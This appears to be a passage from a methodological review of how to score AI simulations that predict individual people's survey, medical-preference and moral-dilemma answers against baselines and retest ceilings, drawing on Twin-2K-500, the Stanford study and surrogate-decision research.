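When a study includes many people, researchers can calculate a score for each person and average the scores, or they can average each of the three figures across people and calculate one score from those averages. The two methods can give greatly different results, as an example with two invented people shows.

| | Floor | Model | Ceiling | Share of the gap closed |
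|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 60 | 75 | 90 | 0.50 |
| Eli | 78 | 74 | 80 | −2.00 |
| Average of the two scores | | | | −0.75 |
| Score from the average figures | 69 | 74.5 | 85 | 0.34 |

Eli's score is extreme because his gap is only 2 points, and it dominates the average of the scores. Calculating the score from the average figures weights each person in proportion to their gap, so Dana counts 15 times as much as Eli. This is usually the better choice, but it describes the sample as a whole and hides how badly the model did for Eli. Reporting how the gain in points varies between people is a good way to show such differences.

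In the first version of their study, Park and colleagues divided each person's score by that person's own retest score, which caused problems for some measures. For survey answers, the average of these ratios was 0.85, the same as dividing the average accuracy (68.85%) by the average retest agreement (81.25%). For personality traits and economic games, they divided correlations, and a person's retest correlation can be close to zero, which can make the ratio extreme. The normalised correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.66, with standard deviations of 1.88 and 2.83. They couldn't calculate a normalised score for average error, because some people repeated their answers perfectly and had a retest error of zero.

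On some questions, the baseline is higher than the ceiling, which makes the combined score misleading. On the lopsided question from earlier, the common answer matched 94% of people's answers, while people's retest answers matched their original ones only 90% of the time. A model that matched 92% would score (92 − 94) ÷ (90 − 94) = 0.50, so it would seem to close half the gap even though it did worse than the common answer. A model that matched 96% would do better than the common answer but score −0.50.

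Using the best possible accuracy as the ceiling prevents this reversal, because a predictor who knows everyone's probabilities can't do worse than the common answer. On this question the ceiling is between 94% and 94.7%, so a persona can add almost nothing. Researchers can leave such questions out, provided they choose the cut-off before they see the model's results and say how many questions they dropped. The score then applies only to the questions that remain. Or they can keep every question and calculate one score from the averages, so that a question with almost no gap barely affects the denominator.

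Finally, the people and the questions are both samples. Suppose a model's gain over the floor has a standard deviation of 10 points between people and also 10 points between questions. With 1,000 people and 25 questions, the choice of people adds a standard error of about 0.3 points (10 ÷ √1,000), while the choice of questions adds 2 points (10 ÷ √25). Testing 10,000 people would not reduce the 2 points. With a gap of 5 points, an error of that size moved the score between 0 and 0.80.

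One remedy is to resample both people and questions from the data many times, with replacement, and recalculate the floor, the model's accuracy, the ceiling and the score each time. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the score is. In the later version of their study, Park and colleagues resampled both people and questions for a test of stereotyping, but only people when they compared accuracy between political groups. Resampling only people is enough to support a claim about those particular questions, but not a claim that the model can predict a person's attitudes in general.

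### Reporting the raw figures

Researchers should report the floor, the model's accuracy and the ceiling next to any combined score, because very different results can produce the same score. A model at 60% between a floor of 50% and a ceiling of 80% has closed a third of the gap, and so has a model at 79% between 78% and 81%. The persona added ten correct answers per hundred in the first case and only one in the second, where an error of 2 points would also matter far more.

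Readers also need the raw figures to recalculate the score with a different limit. Someone who thinks retest agreement is too low a ceiling can replace 80 with 88.7, which lowers the score of the woman's model from 0.33 to 0.19.

They also prevent a common misreading. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the 85% from Park and colleagues isn't a raw agreement rate. The simulations gave the same answer as the person on about 69% of the questions. A reader who takes 85% as the share of correct answers would expect 15 mistakes in every hundred, when there were about 31.

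## How much of what sets one person apart have AI models predicted?

In most tests, AI models have predicted rather little of what sets one person apart. In one widely used public dataset, a language model given a long record of each person's earlier answers captured about a tenth of the lasting differences between people. In a Stanford study of American social attitudes, the model captured far more, perhaps half. The studies asked people different questions and gave the model different information, which probably explains most of the gap.

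### Twin-2K-500

Much of the evidence comes from one group of 2,058 Americans, whose answers to 500 different questions are in the public dataset Twin-2K-500 (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025, *Database Report*). They completed four surveys in early 2025, which took almost two and a half hours in total. The first three contained 14 questions on demographics, 279 on personality, 85 on reasoning and knowledge, and 34 on preferences about money, risk and fairness. Another 48 came from well-known experiments on errors of judgment, and 40 asked whether the person would buy a product at a given price.

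The fourth survey repeated the 88 questions from the experiments and the shopping task. The researchers had left these questions out of the personas, so they could use them both to test the simulations and to retest the people. They scored yes/no answers by exact match and other answers by closeness. They then averaged the scores over 17 tasks, so a single question about a gamble counted as much as all 40 shopping questions.

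People's second answers scored 81.72% for agreement with their first. The simulations, which used GPT-4.1-mini, scored 71.72%, or about 88% of the retest figure. The only baseline in the main comparison was random guessing, which scored 59.17%. The simulations' score was 56% of the way from random guessing to the retest figure.

On several tasks, the simulations' answers varied much less than people's. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the simulations gave the correct number, compared with about 10% of people. About 45% of people but only 4% of the simulations refused a vaccine that could kill, even though the disease was twice as deadly. In a choice between two gambles, every simulation picked the safer one, while people were split.

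### Nineteen new studies of the same people

Peng and colleagues invited the same participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them took part. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a news article or apply for a job. *Science Advances* published the paper, and Scimex carries the news release under the title *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

| What the model knew about the person | Closeness | Average across-people correlation |
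|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full persona, over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving the model the full persona instead of the demographic facts raised accuracy by only 0.002, which could be due to chance. It raised the correlation more, from 0.145 to 0.197, but that is still low. Part of the 0.197 may come from question wording rather than differences between people. Some participants saw different versions of a question, and a model given no information about the participants still reached 0.080 because its predictions changed with the wording.

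On average, a prediction from the full persona, which included the extra answers, differed from one based on demographics by 0.132 of the scale's range. Since accuracy barely rose, these changes must have moved predictions away from people's real answers almost as much as towards them. Some of the changes were probably random, because the model ran at a setting that makes its replies vary.

The simulations were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. These people's answers may be closer to the average, which would make them easier to predict even if the model captured no more of what sets each person apart. To find out, researchers would have to compare each group's accuracy with a baseline for the same group.

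### Splitting an answer into four parts

Taken together, the two studies are puzzling. The same simulated people did 88% as well as the real people did on a retest, yet on new questions their answers hardly correlated with the real ones. Ahn and colleagues explain the difference by splitting each answer into four parts:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The person signal is someone's lasting tendency to answer higher or lower than other people across all questions. The person-by-item signal is what remains of their lasting difference from other people on one question after the person signal is subtracted. In the next table, an invented woman called Fay rates three statements from 0 to 100 on two occasions.

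| | Enjoys cooking | Wants higher fuel taxes | Would let an app plan a holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item mean | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| Person signal | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Person-by-item signal | +20 | −30 | +10 |
| Noise, first time | −5 | +10 | 0 |
| **First answer** | **80** | **25** | **45** |
| Noise, second time | +10 | −5 | −10 |
| **Second answer** | **95** | **10** | **35** |

Fay generally answers 5 points higher than other people. She also likes cooking 20 points more than that would suggest, and fuel taxes 30 points less. These differences stay the same on both occasions, and only the noise changes.

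Using each item's mean to predict Fay's first answer gives an average error of 16.7 points. Adding her person signal to each prediction reduces the error only to 15 points, because most of what is unusual about Fay depends on the question. Also adding the person-by-item signal reduces it to 5 points. The remaining error is noise, which a predictor could match only by luck.

Researchers see only the answers, but they can estimate the size of each part if many people answer twice. They first subtract the item mean from every answer to get its deviation. Then they measure how closely a person's two deviations on the same question agree. The noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on the other, so whatever the two deviations share is stable signal. Finally, they compare a person's deviations on different questions from different occasions, which share only the person signal. Subtracting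 the person signal from the stable signal leaves the person-by-item signal. Ahn and colleagues use the same reasoning but estimate all the parts at once with a single statistical model.

They applied this to 49 questions from Twin-2K-500, which people had answered twice, typically about four weeks apart. The variance in deviations divided as follows:

100% = 6.4% person signal + 54.8% person-by-item signal + 38.8% noise

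The two signals add up to 61.2% of this variance, the most that any predictor could explain. A correlation can't exceed the square root of reliability, so a perfect predictor would correlate with the deviations at about 0.78. Almost nine-tenths of the stable signal is specific to particular questions, so knowing that someone tends to give high ratings helps very little. A simulation has to work out which questions that person will answer unusually.

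### How much the model captured

Ahn and colleagues scored the simulations by subtracting each item's mean human answer from both the predictions and the actual answers, then squaring the correlation between the two sets of deviations. In Twin-2K-500, the simulations explained 5.28% of the variance, about 9% of the 61.2% ceiling. Of the nearly 95% left unexplained, noise accounts for about 39 percentage points and lasting differences between people for about 56.

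The deviations in people's own earlier answers correlated with those in their later answers at 0.61, so they explained about 37% of the variance, seven times as much as the model did. The earlier answers recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal and 88% of the person signal, compared with 10% and 32% for the model.

Ahn and colleagues also recreated the scoring that Toubia and colleagues had used and added the missing floor. The retest scored 81.63, the model 72.65 and the item mean 75.56. (The first two differ slightly from the original figures because this is a reconstruction.) The model therefore reached 89.0% of the retest score, but predicting the average for everyone reached 92.6%. By the share of the gap closed, the model's score is

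(72.65 − 75.56) ÷ (81.63 − 75.56) = −0.48

A model could therefore have reached the original 88% while predicting very little about how individuals differ, because most of that score came from predicting which questions get higher answers.

The simulations distinguished between people about equally badly in Twin-2K-500 and in the new studies by Peng and colleagues. The 5.28% in Twin-2K-500 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.23, and the 4.44% in the new studies to 0.21, so harder questions don't seem to explain the low correlations in the new studies. The results seemed to disagree because one measure gives credit for predicting the item mean and the other doesn't.

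The item mean also beat the model in two other datasets. One is a survey of the 2016 American election, for which Argyle and colleagues generated predictions with GPT-3. The other, SocSci210, contains data from 210 social science experiments. A model called Socrates was trained on 170 of them, and the other 40 were held out for testing.

| Data | Model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Variance in deviations explained |
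|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.28% |
| The new studies by Peng and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.44% |
| 2016 election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |
| SocSci210, held-out experiments | Socrates | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.83% |

Accuracy is defined slightly differently in each row, so the model should be compared with the item mean in the same row. These scores are based mostly on absolute error, so the item median would probably have been an even stronger baseline.

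A model can explain some of the deviations and still predict less accurately than the item mean, because a squared correlation ignores errors in the predictions' average and spread. In the new studies, the predictions typically varied 0.63 times as much as people's answers. When each set of deviations is measured from its own average, the squared correlation is 5.7%, a correlation of about 0.24. By the formula given earlier for comparing a model with the item mean, the predictions' squared error would be about 10% higher than the item mean's even if their averages were right, and the model's average for a question was typically off by 8.6 points out of 100. If researchers corrected the averages and shrank the predicted deviations by the right amount, the model's squared error would be only about 6% lower than the item mean's.

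The simulations are specific to each person to a small but real degree. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned each person's predictions for the new studies to someone else in the same study, 10,000 times, the variance explained fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%. An accuracy score alone would not have shown that the predictions were specific to each person.

### Richer personas, regression and fine-tuning

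A longer persona improves predictions, but with diminishing returns. In the new studies, GPT-4.1 explained 0.10% of the variance in deviations with no persona, 2.19% with 14 demographic facts and 4.44% with the full persona. The demographic facts produced about half the gain of the full persona, which contains more than 500 answers. They didn't help the model predict a person's general tendency to answer high or low, and the full persona recovered only about a tenth of that signal.

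These figures all come from a setting that makes the model's replies as repeatable as possible. At the default setting, which adds randomness, the full persona explained 3.05%, less than the 3.69% from a short summary of the same person's traits. Changing the setting therefore mattered about as much as choosing between a summary and the full record. Researchers who test personas with a single random reply per question may be measuring the randomness as well as the persona.

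Either the records lack the information needed to predict people's deviations, or the language model fails to use it. To estimate how much of this information the records contain, Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps its weights small to avoid fitting noise. For each question, they trained it on other participants' records and answers, then used it to predict the deviations of people who were not in the training data. The regression explained 15.35% of the variance in Twin-2K-500 and 9.00% in the new studies, while the language model explained 5.28% and 4.44%.

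The regression had an advantage because the language model was not given anyone's answers to the target question, so Ahn and colleagues treat the regression as a reference rather than a competitor. On the Twin-2K-500 questions, the regression explained nearly three times as much as the model did, so the records contained useful information that the model did not use. The records may also lack much of the information needed, since even the regression reached only a quarter of the 61.2% ceiling, though a more flexible method might extract more from them.

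Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new examples, reduced the person-by-item signal recovered in both comparisons where Ahn and colleagues could measure its effect. Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers and tested it on the new studies. Its predictions became less alike, with their spread rising from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the signal fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points of the variance in deviations. For the fine-tuned model in Twin-2K-500, it fell from 5.67 to 0.52 percentage points.

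Making predictions vary more from person to person increases their error unless the added variation matches how people actually differ. If predictions correlate at 0.15 with people's answers, widening their spread from 63% to 93% of the human spread raises their squared error from 1.21 to 1.59 times the squared error of predicting the item mean for everyone. The fine-tuned model for the new studies also had a larger error on the averages, 20.3 points instead of 8.6.

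Results on SocSci210 suggest that fine-tuning teaches a model more about particular questions than about how people differ in general. One version of Socrates, a fine-tuned model, explained 7.57% of the variance in the experiments it had trained on but 0.73% in the held-out ones. GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training, explained 1.50% in the first set and 1.77% in the second. A fine-tuned model's score on studies it trained on can therefore overstate how well it predicts individuals in new studies.

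### How far to trust these estimates

The split into four parts requires answers that can be averaged, so Ahn and colleagues used only questions with ordered options between fixed endpoints. That left 133 outcomes from the new studies and 49 of 126 questions from Twin-2K-500. The share of variance the model explained depends heavily on the choice of questions. It was 14.3% on the 16 Twin-2K-500 questions with five-point scales and 0.94% on the ten with scales from 0 to 100. A single figure such as 5.28% therefore averages very different results.

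The scored predictions had already been published by other researchers, except those for SocSci210, which came from a new run of the released model. Those researchers chose the models, and some are old. The results show how well these particular simulations worked, and a better prompt or model might do better.

The ceiling for the new studies also comes from other data. Participants answered each question in those studies only once, so Ahn and colleagues assumed that 61.2% of the variance was stable, as in Twin-2K-500. On that assumption, the full persona recovered 9.0% of the person-by-item signal. If the true retest correlation were only 0.40, there would be less signal, and the same predictions would have recovered about 16% of it. That is still a small share, so the general conclusion doesn't depend on the exact ceiling.

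### Other recent tests

Ahn and colleagues cite several other studies from 2026 in which models also predicted individuals weakly. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* reports a median across-people correlation of 0.028. Ana Stojanov found averages between 0.08 and 0.29, depending on the persona. Kinzinger and Hartmann simulated respondents from socio-economic survey data and found that a model with no persona answered many questions correctly, because those questions have a common answer that the model can guess. Jia and colleagues, who ran the test on the Dutch household panel discussed earlier, advise the most caution when using digital personas to predict individuals.

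Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that support using language models in place of human participants. Thirty-five tested only averages or other group-level results, and 11 also tested the spread of answers. Only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions, and none reported the item mean as a baseline. The six include the first version of the Stanford study.

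### Why did the Stanford simulations do better?

The current version of the Stanford study includes a floor, which is the score from guessing the most common answer. Park and colleagues report 72.8% raw agreement for simulations built from both interviews and surveys, compared with 59.3% for the floor and 79.5% for the retest. These simulations closed about two-thirds of the gap between the floor and the retest, whereas those in Twin-2K-500 scored below the floor.

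Differences in scoring explain some of this. The Stanford study counted exact matches, while most of the Twin-2K-500 score came from closeness, which favours predicting the mean answer to each item. Scoring by closeness also narrows the range of scores. The floor and the retest were only 6 points apart in Twin-2K-500, compared with 20 in the Stanford study, so a small shortfall below the floor became a large negative share of that gap.

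But scoring can't be the main reason, because the Stanford simulations also did better on correlations. On questions with ordered options, their answers correlated at 0.64 with people's answers, compared with 0.76 when people retook the questions themselves. The 0.64 is a polychoric correlation, which estimates how strongly the attitudes behind the answer categories are related and is usually higher than an ordinary correlation. If Park and colleagues calculated it separately for each question, as is normal, knowing each question's average answer can't have raised it. Squaring 0.64 and dividing by 0.76 suggests that the simulations captured very roughly half of the stable differences between people, far more than the tenth or so in Twin-2K-500.

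Another possible reason is that Park and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. But newer models were not reliably better among those Peng and colleagues tried. With the full persona and its default setting, GPT-4.1 explained 3.05% of the variance in deviations, GPT-5 2.19% and Gemini 3 Pro 2.81%. The Stanford results don't depend on the strongest model either. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, scored 69.0% with the same interviews and surveys and no fine-tuning.

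The history of the Stanford study suggests the same thing. Its first version, from 2024, reported about 69% raw agreement from interviews alone, and the current version reports 69.4% with a model two years newer. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers have since made the test harder by removing questions that overlapped with the interview. A newer model probably adds a few points but seems unlikely to account for the whole difference. Running Opus 5.5 on the Twin-2K-500 questions would settle this.

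The kind of question matters more. Park and colleagues had the same participants play economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The interviews and surveys improved predictions of participants' attitudes but not of their choices in the games, where the average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with all the information. Participants' own retest error was 0.21.

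Twin-2K-500 contains a similar contrast. In one task, people said whether they supported each of ten policies and estimated what percentage of the public supported it. The other 29 questions came from experiments on judgment. The next table gives percentages of the variance in deviations within each group of questions.

| Questions | Person-by-item signal available | Recovered by the model | Recovered by the person's earlier answers |
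|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7 | 13.4 | 38.8 |
| Estimates of public support | 33.9 | 1.5 | 15.8 |
| Experiments on judgment | 49.7 | 0.4 | 25.6 |

The model recovered about a quarter of the available signal in people's policy views but almost none in the judgment experiments, although people differed from each other in lasting ways there too. The experiments were noisier, but that can't explain the result, because a person's earlier answers still recovered about half of the signal.

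In the new studies, Peng and colleagues found higher correlations for outcomes that involved cognitive skills or personality, and lower ones for political outcomes and those where people might want to give a socially acceptable answer. The difference between cognitive and political outcomes is the opposite of what we would expect if models could predict attitudes but not reasoning.

Both sets of results fit better with the idea that predictions are more accurate when the persona relates closely to the target question. The personas in the new studies contained 85 answers about reasoning and knowledge and 279 about personality, which bear directly on cognitive skills and personality. They also included each person's party and ideology, which are good clues to whether someone supports a familiar policy, but some of the political questions were unusual, such as what people think of someone who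 donates to both parties. In the 2016 election survey, GPT-3's predictions explained 21% of the variance in people's ideology and 19% in their party, two answers that are strongly linked in America, but only 0.05% of the variance in patriotism.

The Stanford personas were closely related to the questions in this sense. The interviews covered people's lives and their views on society, and the survey personas contained answers to other questions from the same survey. The researchers removed near-duplicates, but someone's answers about religion and family still help a good deal in predicting their view of abortion, while a personality test helps much less in predicting whether they will fall for a trick question about probabilities.

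The statistical models support this explanation. Park and colleagues trained decision trees on other participants' answers to the target questions, and the trees scored 72.6% using demographics and the other survey answers. The simulations, which had no such training but also used the interviews, scored 72.8%. Fine-tuning the Qwen model on other participants' answers to the same questions raised its score from 69.0% to 75.2%. A fine-tuned version given only demographics scored 62.2%, so the training helped little without detailed information about the person.

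In Twin-2K-500, by contrast, a regression with the same kind of training explained nearly three times as much as the language model. This is probably because language models are trained on a lot of text about how religion and politics relate to other opinions, and much less about what sort of person ignores a base rate. For familiar social attitudes, a model may already have learned much of what it could learn from other people's answers.

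None of these studies varied how closely a persona related to the target questions while keeping its length the same, so the explanation remains an inference. Researchers could test it by giving a model two personas of equal length for the same person, one on the topic of the target questions and one on another topic, and comparing how much of the person-by-item signal the model recovers from each.

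## Do the same limits apply to medical, moral and personalised-assistant predictions?

The same limits apply, but few studies in these fields measure both a ceiling and a baseline. The main comparisons of predictions about patients have a baseline but no ceiling. Researchers have put the same moral dilemmas to the same people as many as 20 times, which gives a good ceiling, but the results for chatbots come from studies of other people. For an assistant that learns one user's taste in replies, the baseline is a model shared by all users, and measuring the ceiling requires repeated choices from the same users.

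### Relatives' predictions of a patient's wishes

When a patient can no longer make decisions, most American states direct doctors to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who should choose the treatment the patient would have chosen. The surrogate therefore has to predict one person's judgments, as an AI simulation does. To test surrogates, researchers describe hypothetical illnesses to people who can still decide, ask which treatments they would want, and ask each person's surrogate to predict the answers.

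Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their earlier review of 16 such studies, which covered 2,595 pairs of patient and surrogate and 19,526 predictions. Surrogates were correct about 68% of the time. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* collects similar results, with a median of 71%. In the earlier review, surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy. But a 1994 study of 50 pairs found much higher accuracy among those who had talked about the patient's preferences.

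Shalowitz and colleagues then tested a crude rule that uses no information about the patient. It predicts that people want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and don't want it otherwise. The rule matched 78.5% of patients' choices, and surrogates matched 78.4% in the same scenarios. The rule's 78.5% isn't comparable with the surrogates' overall 68%, because the scenarios that suited the rule were probably easier. The true floor in those scenarios is at least as high as the rule's score, because the rule gives everyone in a scenario the same answer.

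A study of 200 pairs, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, used four hypothetical stroke scenarios. Patients chose between a clot-dissolving drug and an alternative: no treatment, a procedure to remove the clot, or one of two kinds of clinical trial.

| The drug or… | Surrogates' predictions | Most common choice | Surrogates' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
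| Clot removal | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
| A standard trial | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
| An adaptive trial | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |
| Average | 76.5% | 81.1% | |

The figures for the most common choice are calculated from the study's counts, and those for the adaptive trial also use its overall average. In every scenario, surrogates predicted less accurately than someone who always guessed the most common choice. The comparison is fair because leaving out any one patient would not change which choice was most common.

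The surrogates knew a little about the patients' preferences. They predicted that 27 patients would join the standard trial, and nine of those (33%) wanted to, compared with 21.5% of all patients. But since most of the 27 did not want to join, predicting "no" for all of them would have been more accurate.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* makes the stronger claim that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. A score of 68% on yes/no questions contradicts this if chance means a coin toss, but the low kappas in the stroke study come close to supporting it if chance means chance agreement as kappa defines it.

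The ceiling is much less certain. Shalowitz and colleagues say nobody knows why surrogates are so often wrong, and unstable wishes could be part of the reason. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a review by Auriemma and colleagues found that most patients' wishes about end-of-life care were stable, but about 30% changed theirs unpredictably.

Retest agreement is the share of answers that people repeat, so it can't be read directly from the share of patients who change an answer. Suppose 30% of patients change at least one of ten yes/no answers. If every answer is equally likely to change, and the changes are independent, people repeat 96.5% of their answers. But if 30% change their answer to one particular question, retest agreement on that question is only 70%. The best possible accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 70% to 98%. Surrogates who are right 68% of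 the time would be nearly perfect if the limit were 70%, but poor if it were 98%.

A later review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, also counts any change during a study as instability, so patients look less stable when a study lasts longer or has more rounds, even if their consistency from one round to the next is the same.

### Statistical and personalised predictors for patients

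Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, large surveys would ask people what treatment they would want in various situations and record facts such as their age, religion, education, attitudes and experience of illness. A statistical model would then estimate how likely a patient with similar characteristics is to want a treatment. It should do better than the floor because it uses some facts about the patient.

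The personalised version would use a language model fine-tuned on text by or about the patient. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) set out the idea and said it was still only theoretical. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who support the idea, report a first test by another group. That group built a similar prototype with somewhat different machine-learning methods, and it reached an average accuracy of up to 70.6%. Its developers, who include two earlier critics of the idea, consider it at least as accurate as typical surrogates.

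That comparison is weak because the typical surrogates answered different questions about different patients. In the stroke study alone, surrogates' accuracy ranged from 49% to 96%, depending on the scenario. To judge the prototype's 70.6%, we would need the floor and ceiling for the same people and questions.

Earp and colleagues also cite an interview study in which a language model was about 85% accurate, which they describe as approaching people's retest reliability. The 85% figure appears to be the normalised accuracy from the first version of the Stanford study, where raw agreement was only about 69%.

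Testing such a predictor on the patients it is meant for is even harder. An unconscious patient can't say whether a prediction is right, and a patient who recovers may no longer want what she wanted before. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictions on healthy people's answers to imagined scenarios. Where possible, they would also include patients known to be close to losing the ability to decide, and compare the predictions with what those patients say shortly before losing it and after any recovery. The two sets of answers would also show how stable the patients' wishes were, though illness may have changed them.

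### Does a population guess respect the patient?

Suppose nine people in ten would refuse a ventilator in a certain condition, and doctors withhold it from a woman for that reason. If she would also have refused it, the decision matches her wishes, but it was not based on anything about her. Critics say this fails to respect her, even when the guess is right. As *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* states the objection, medical decisions should follow from the patient's own values, not from broad correlations with race, age or social status.

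One reply is that giving her the treatment she wanted is a way of respecting her, and that relatives often fail to choose that treatment. But people may care who decides as well as what is decided. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people say in an advance directive, a document with instructions for their future care, whether they prefer a surrogate or a statistical prediction. If the woman has chosen the prediction, doctors who use it are following her own decision, even though the prediction itself doesn't take her into account.

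*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* notes that earlier research found strong support for these predictors among patients. In its own interviews, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea. The other five said they would decide by the patient's best interests, so they had no use for a prediction of her wishes. This support doesn't fully answer the objection. If a patient never said how she wanted others to decide for her, assuming she would accept a statistical prediction because most people do is also a guess about her based on other people.

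Earp and colleagues answer the objection by basing the prediction on the patient's own data. This works only if those data make the predictions more accurate, so the ethical argument depends on the personalisation gain. A language model given years of someone's emails can still make the same predictions it would make for anyone else. If its accuracy is no higher than the floor, doctors may be relying on a population guess that they believe to be personal.

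Some critics would object even to a predictor with a large gain, because their objection isn't about accuracy. According to Earp and colleagues, Starke and Jox argue that respecting a patient requires understanding her reasons, which takes a long personal relationship. Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on what "understanding" means, and that people don't always reach their preferences by reasoning.

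### The same moral dilemmas, up to 20 times

Of the three cases, only moral choices have a good estimate of the ceiling. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in, for example, how many years of life they would gain and how many elderly relatives depended on them. People made 60 choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the choices came up twice in every session. The researchers varied the order of the facts and swapped the patients' positions to make these repeats harder to recognise.

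Their measure of stability is the share of times that a person made her more common choice. If she picked patient A 16 times out of 20, her stability is 80%. Stability therefore estimates the best possible accuracy, which is higher than her retest agreement. The estimate is slightly too high because the researchers identify the usual choice from the same answers they score. Someone who tossed a coin all 20 times would average a stability of 59% rather than 50%.

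The study's figures for the 52 people who answered enough questions give both limits.

| Repeated choices | Floor: everyone's most common choice | Ceiling: each person's own usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Three on which nearly everyone agrees | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Three that divide people | 62.7% | 86.7% |

Personalising a model cannot improve its score on the first three. Their ceiling is slightly below the floor, probably because one is averaged over answers and the other over people. Information about the person could raise the score by up to 24 points on the three on which people disagree.

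The choice of ceiling matters here too. Judging by how much stability varied between people, retest agreement on the three divisive choices was about 80%. A model that matched 75% of answers would have a normalised accuracy of 0.94 if its score were divided by retest agreement. But it would reach 87% of the best possible accuracy, and close only about half of the gap between the floor and that ceiling.

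Boerstler and colleagues also describe a study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong of dilemmas in which sacrificing some people would save others. Between 8% and 20% of participants switched between saying that someone should and should not make the sacrifice. The least stable dilemmas were about as unstable as the divisive kidney choices. In those choices, two answers from the same person differed about 20% of the time, although people departed from their usual choice only 12% to 14% of the time.

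On one of the divisive choices, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it, so haste doesn't seem to explain the instability. Their answers were also less stable when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. Repeated choices between gambles show the same pattern.

### Models fitted to one person's moral choices

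Unstable choices make it harder both to predict a person's answers and to learn her priorities. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80% to 85% of pairs on average. Models of different people agreed on 73% to 80%, so even a model fitted to a stranger's choices would predict much of what someone chooses.

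Some of the disagreement came from fitting the models. The researchers simulated a decision-maker with fixed rules, and models fitted to its separate sessions still agreed on only 88% to 90% of pairs. With 60 choices per session, even perfectly consistent people would have looked somewhat inconsistent. The comparison between people used models fitted to all of each person's sessions, so it contained less of this error. People therefore probably differ from each other by more than the five- or six-point gap suggests.

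In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the dilemma, so the best possible accuracy is roughly 80% to 94%. These participants may be unusually consistent, since 1,410 people started the study and most dropped out or failed attention checks.

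Keswani and colleagues trained small neural networks on 80% of each person's choices and tested them on the rest. They grouped people by two kinds of stability, whether the person repeated their choices and whether models from their successive sessions agreed. One type of network had an error rate 16 points higher for people who were unstable in both ways than for people who were stable in both. A lower ceiling must explain part of this, but the unstable people also considered more facts about the patients, which makes their choices harder to learn. The grouping is also partly circular, because a person whose sessions produce conflicting models is hard to model almost by definition.

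The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, on everyone's choices together, and it made more errors than the individual networks in every group. We can't attribute the whole difference to personalisation, because GPT-2 is also a different kind of model from the individual networks. A fair baseline would be the same kind of network trained on other people's choices.

The comparison does show that the stable group benefited more from individual models. The individual networks' error rate was 16 points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one, while GPT-2's was only five points higher, so the networks' advantage over GPT-2 was 11 points larger for the stable group. This makes sense because a model can't learn much about a person from choices that vary at random.

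In three of four tests, predictions for the people who were unstable in both ways also became less accurate as the number of questions since the training data increased. Constant noise would make predictions equally inaccurate throughout, so these people were either changing their priorities or answering more erratically as they got tired. Other participants came to rely more on the fact they considered most important, which could also reflect either fatigue or a more settled view. Keswani and colleagues point out that we can't tell these explanations apart from choices alone. The difference matters for the ceiling because a model should follow a change of view but not a lapse of attention.

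### Language models and individual moral judgments

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can learn one person's priorities from examples. They used data from 132 people who had each made 40 choices between kidney patients. The models predicted 20 of each person's choices, first without any information about the person and then after seeing the other 20. For comparison, the researchers trained a decision tree and a small neural network on the same 20 examples for each person.

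| Predictor | Without examples | With 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Eight language models, average | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9% | 54.4% |
| Decision tree | not applicable | 76.6% |
| Small neural network | not applicable | 82.4% |

On average, the examples didn't help the eight language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained almost six points and DeepSeek-V3 lost almost six, so the examples changed the predictions but didn't reliably improve them. Newer models have since replaced all eight and might use the examples better.

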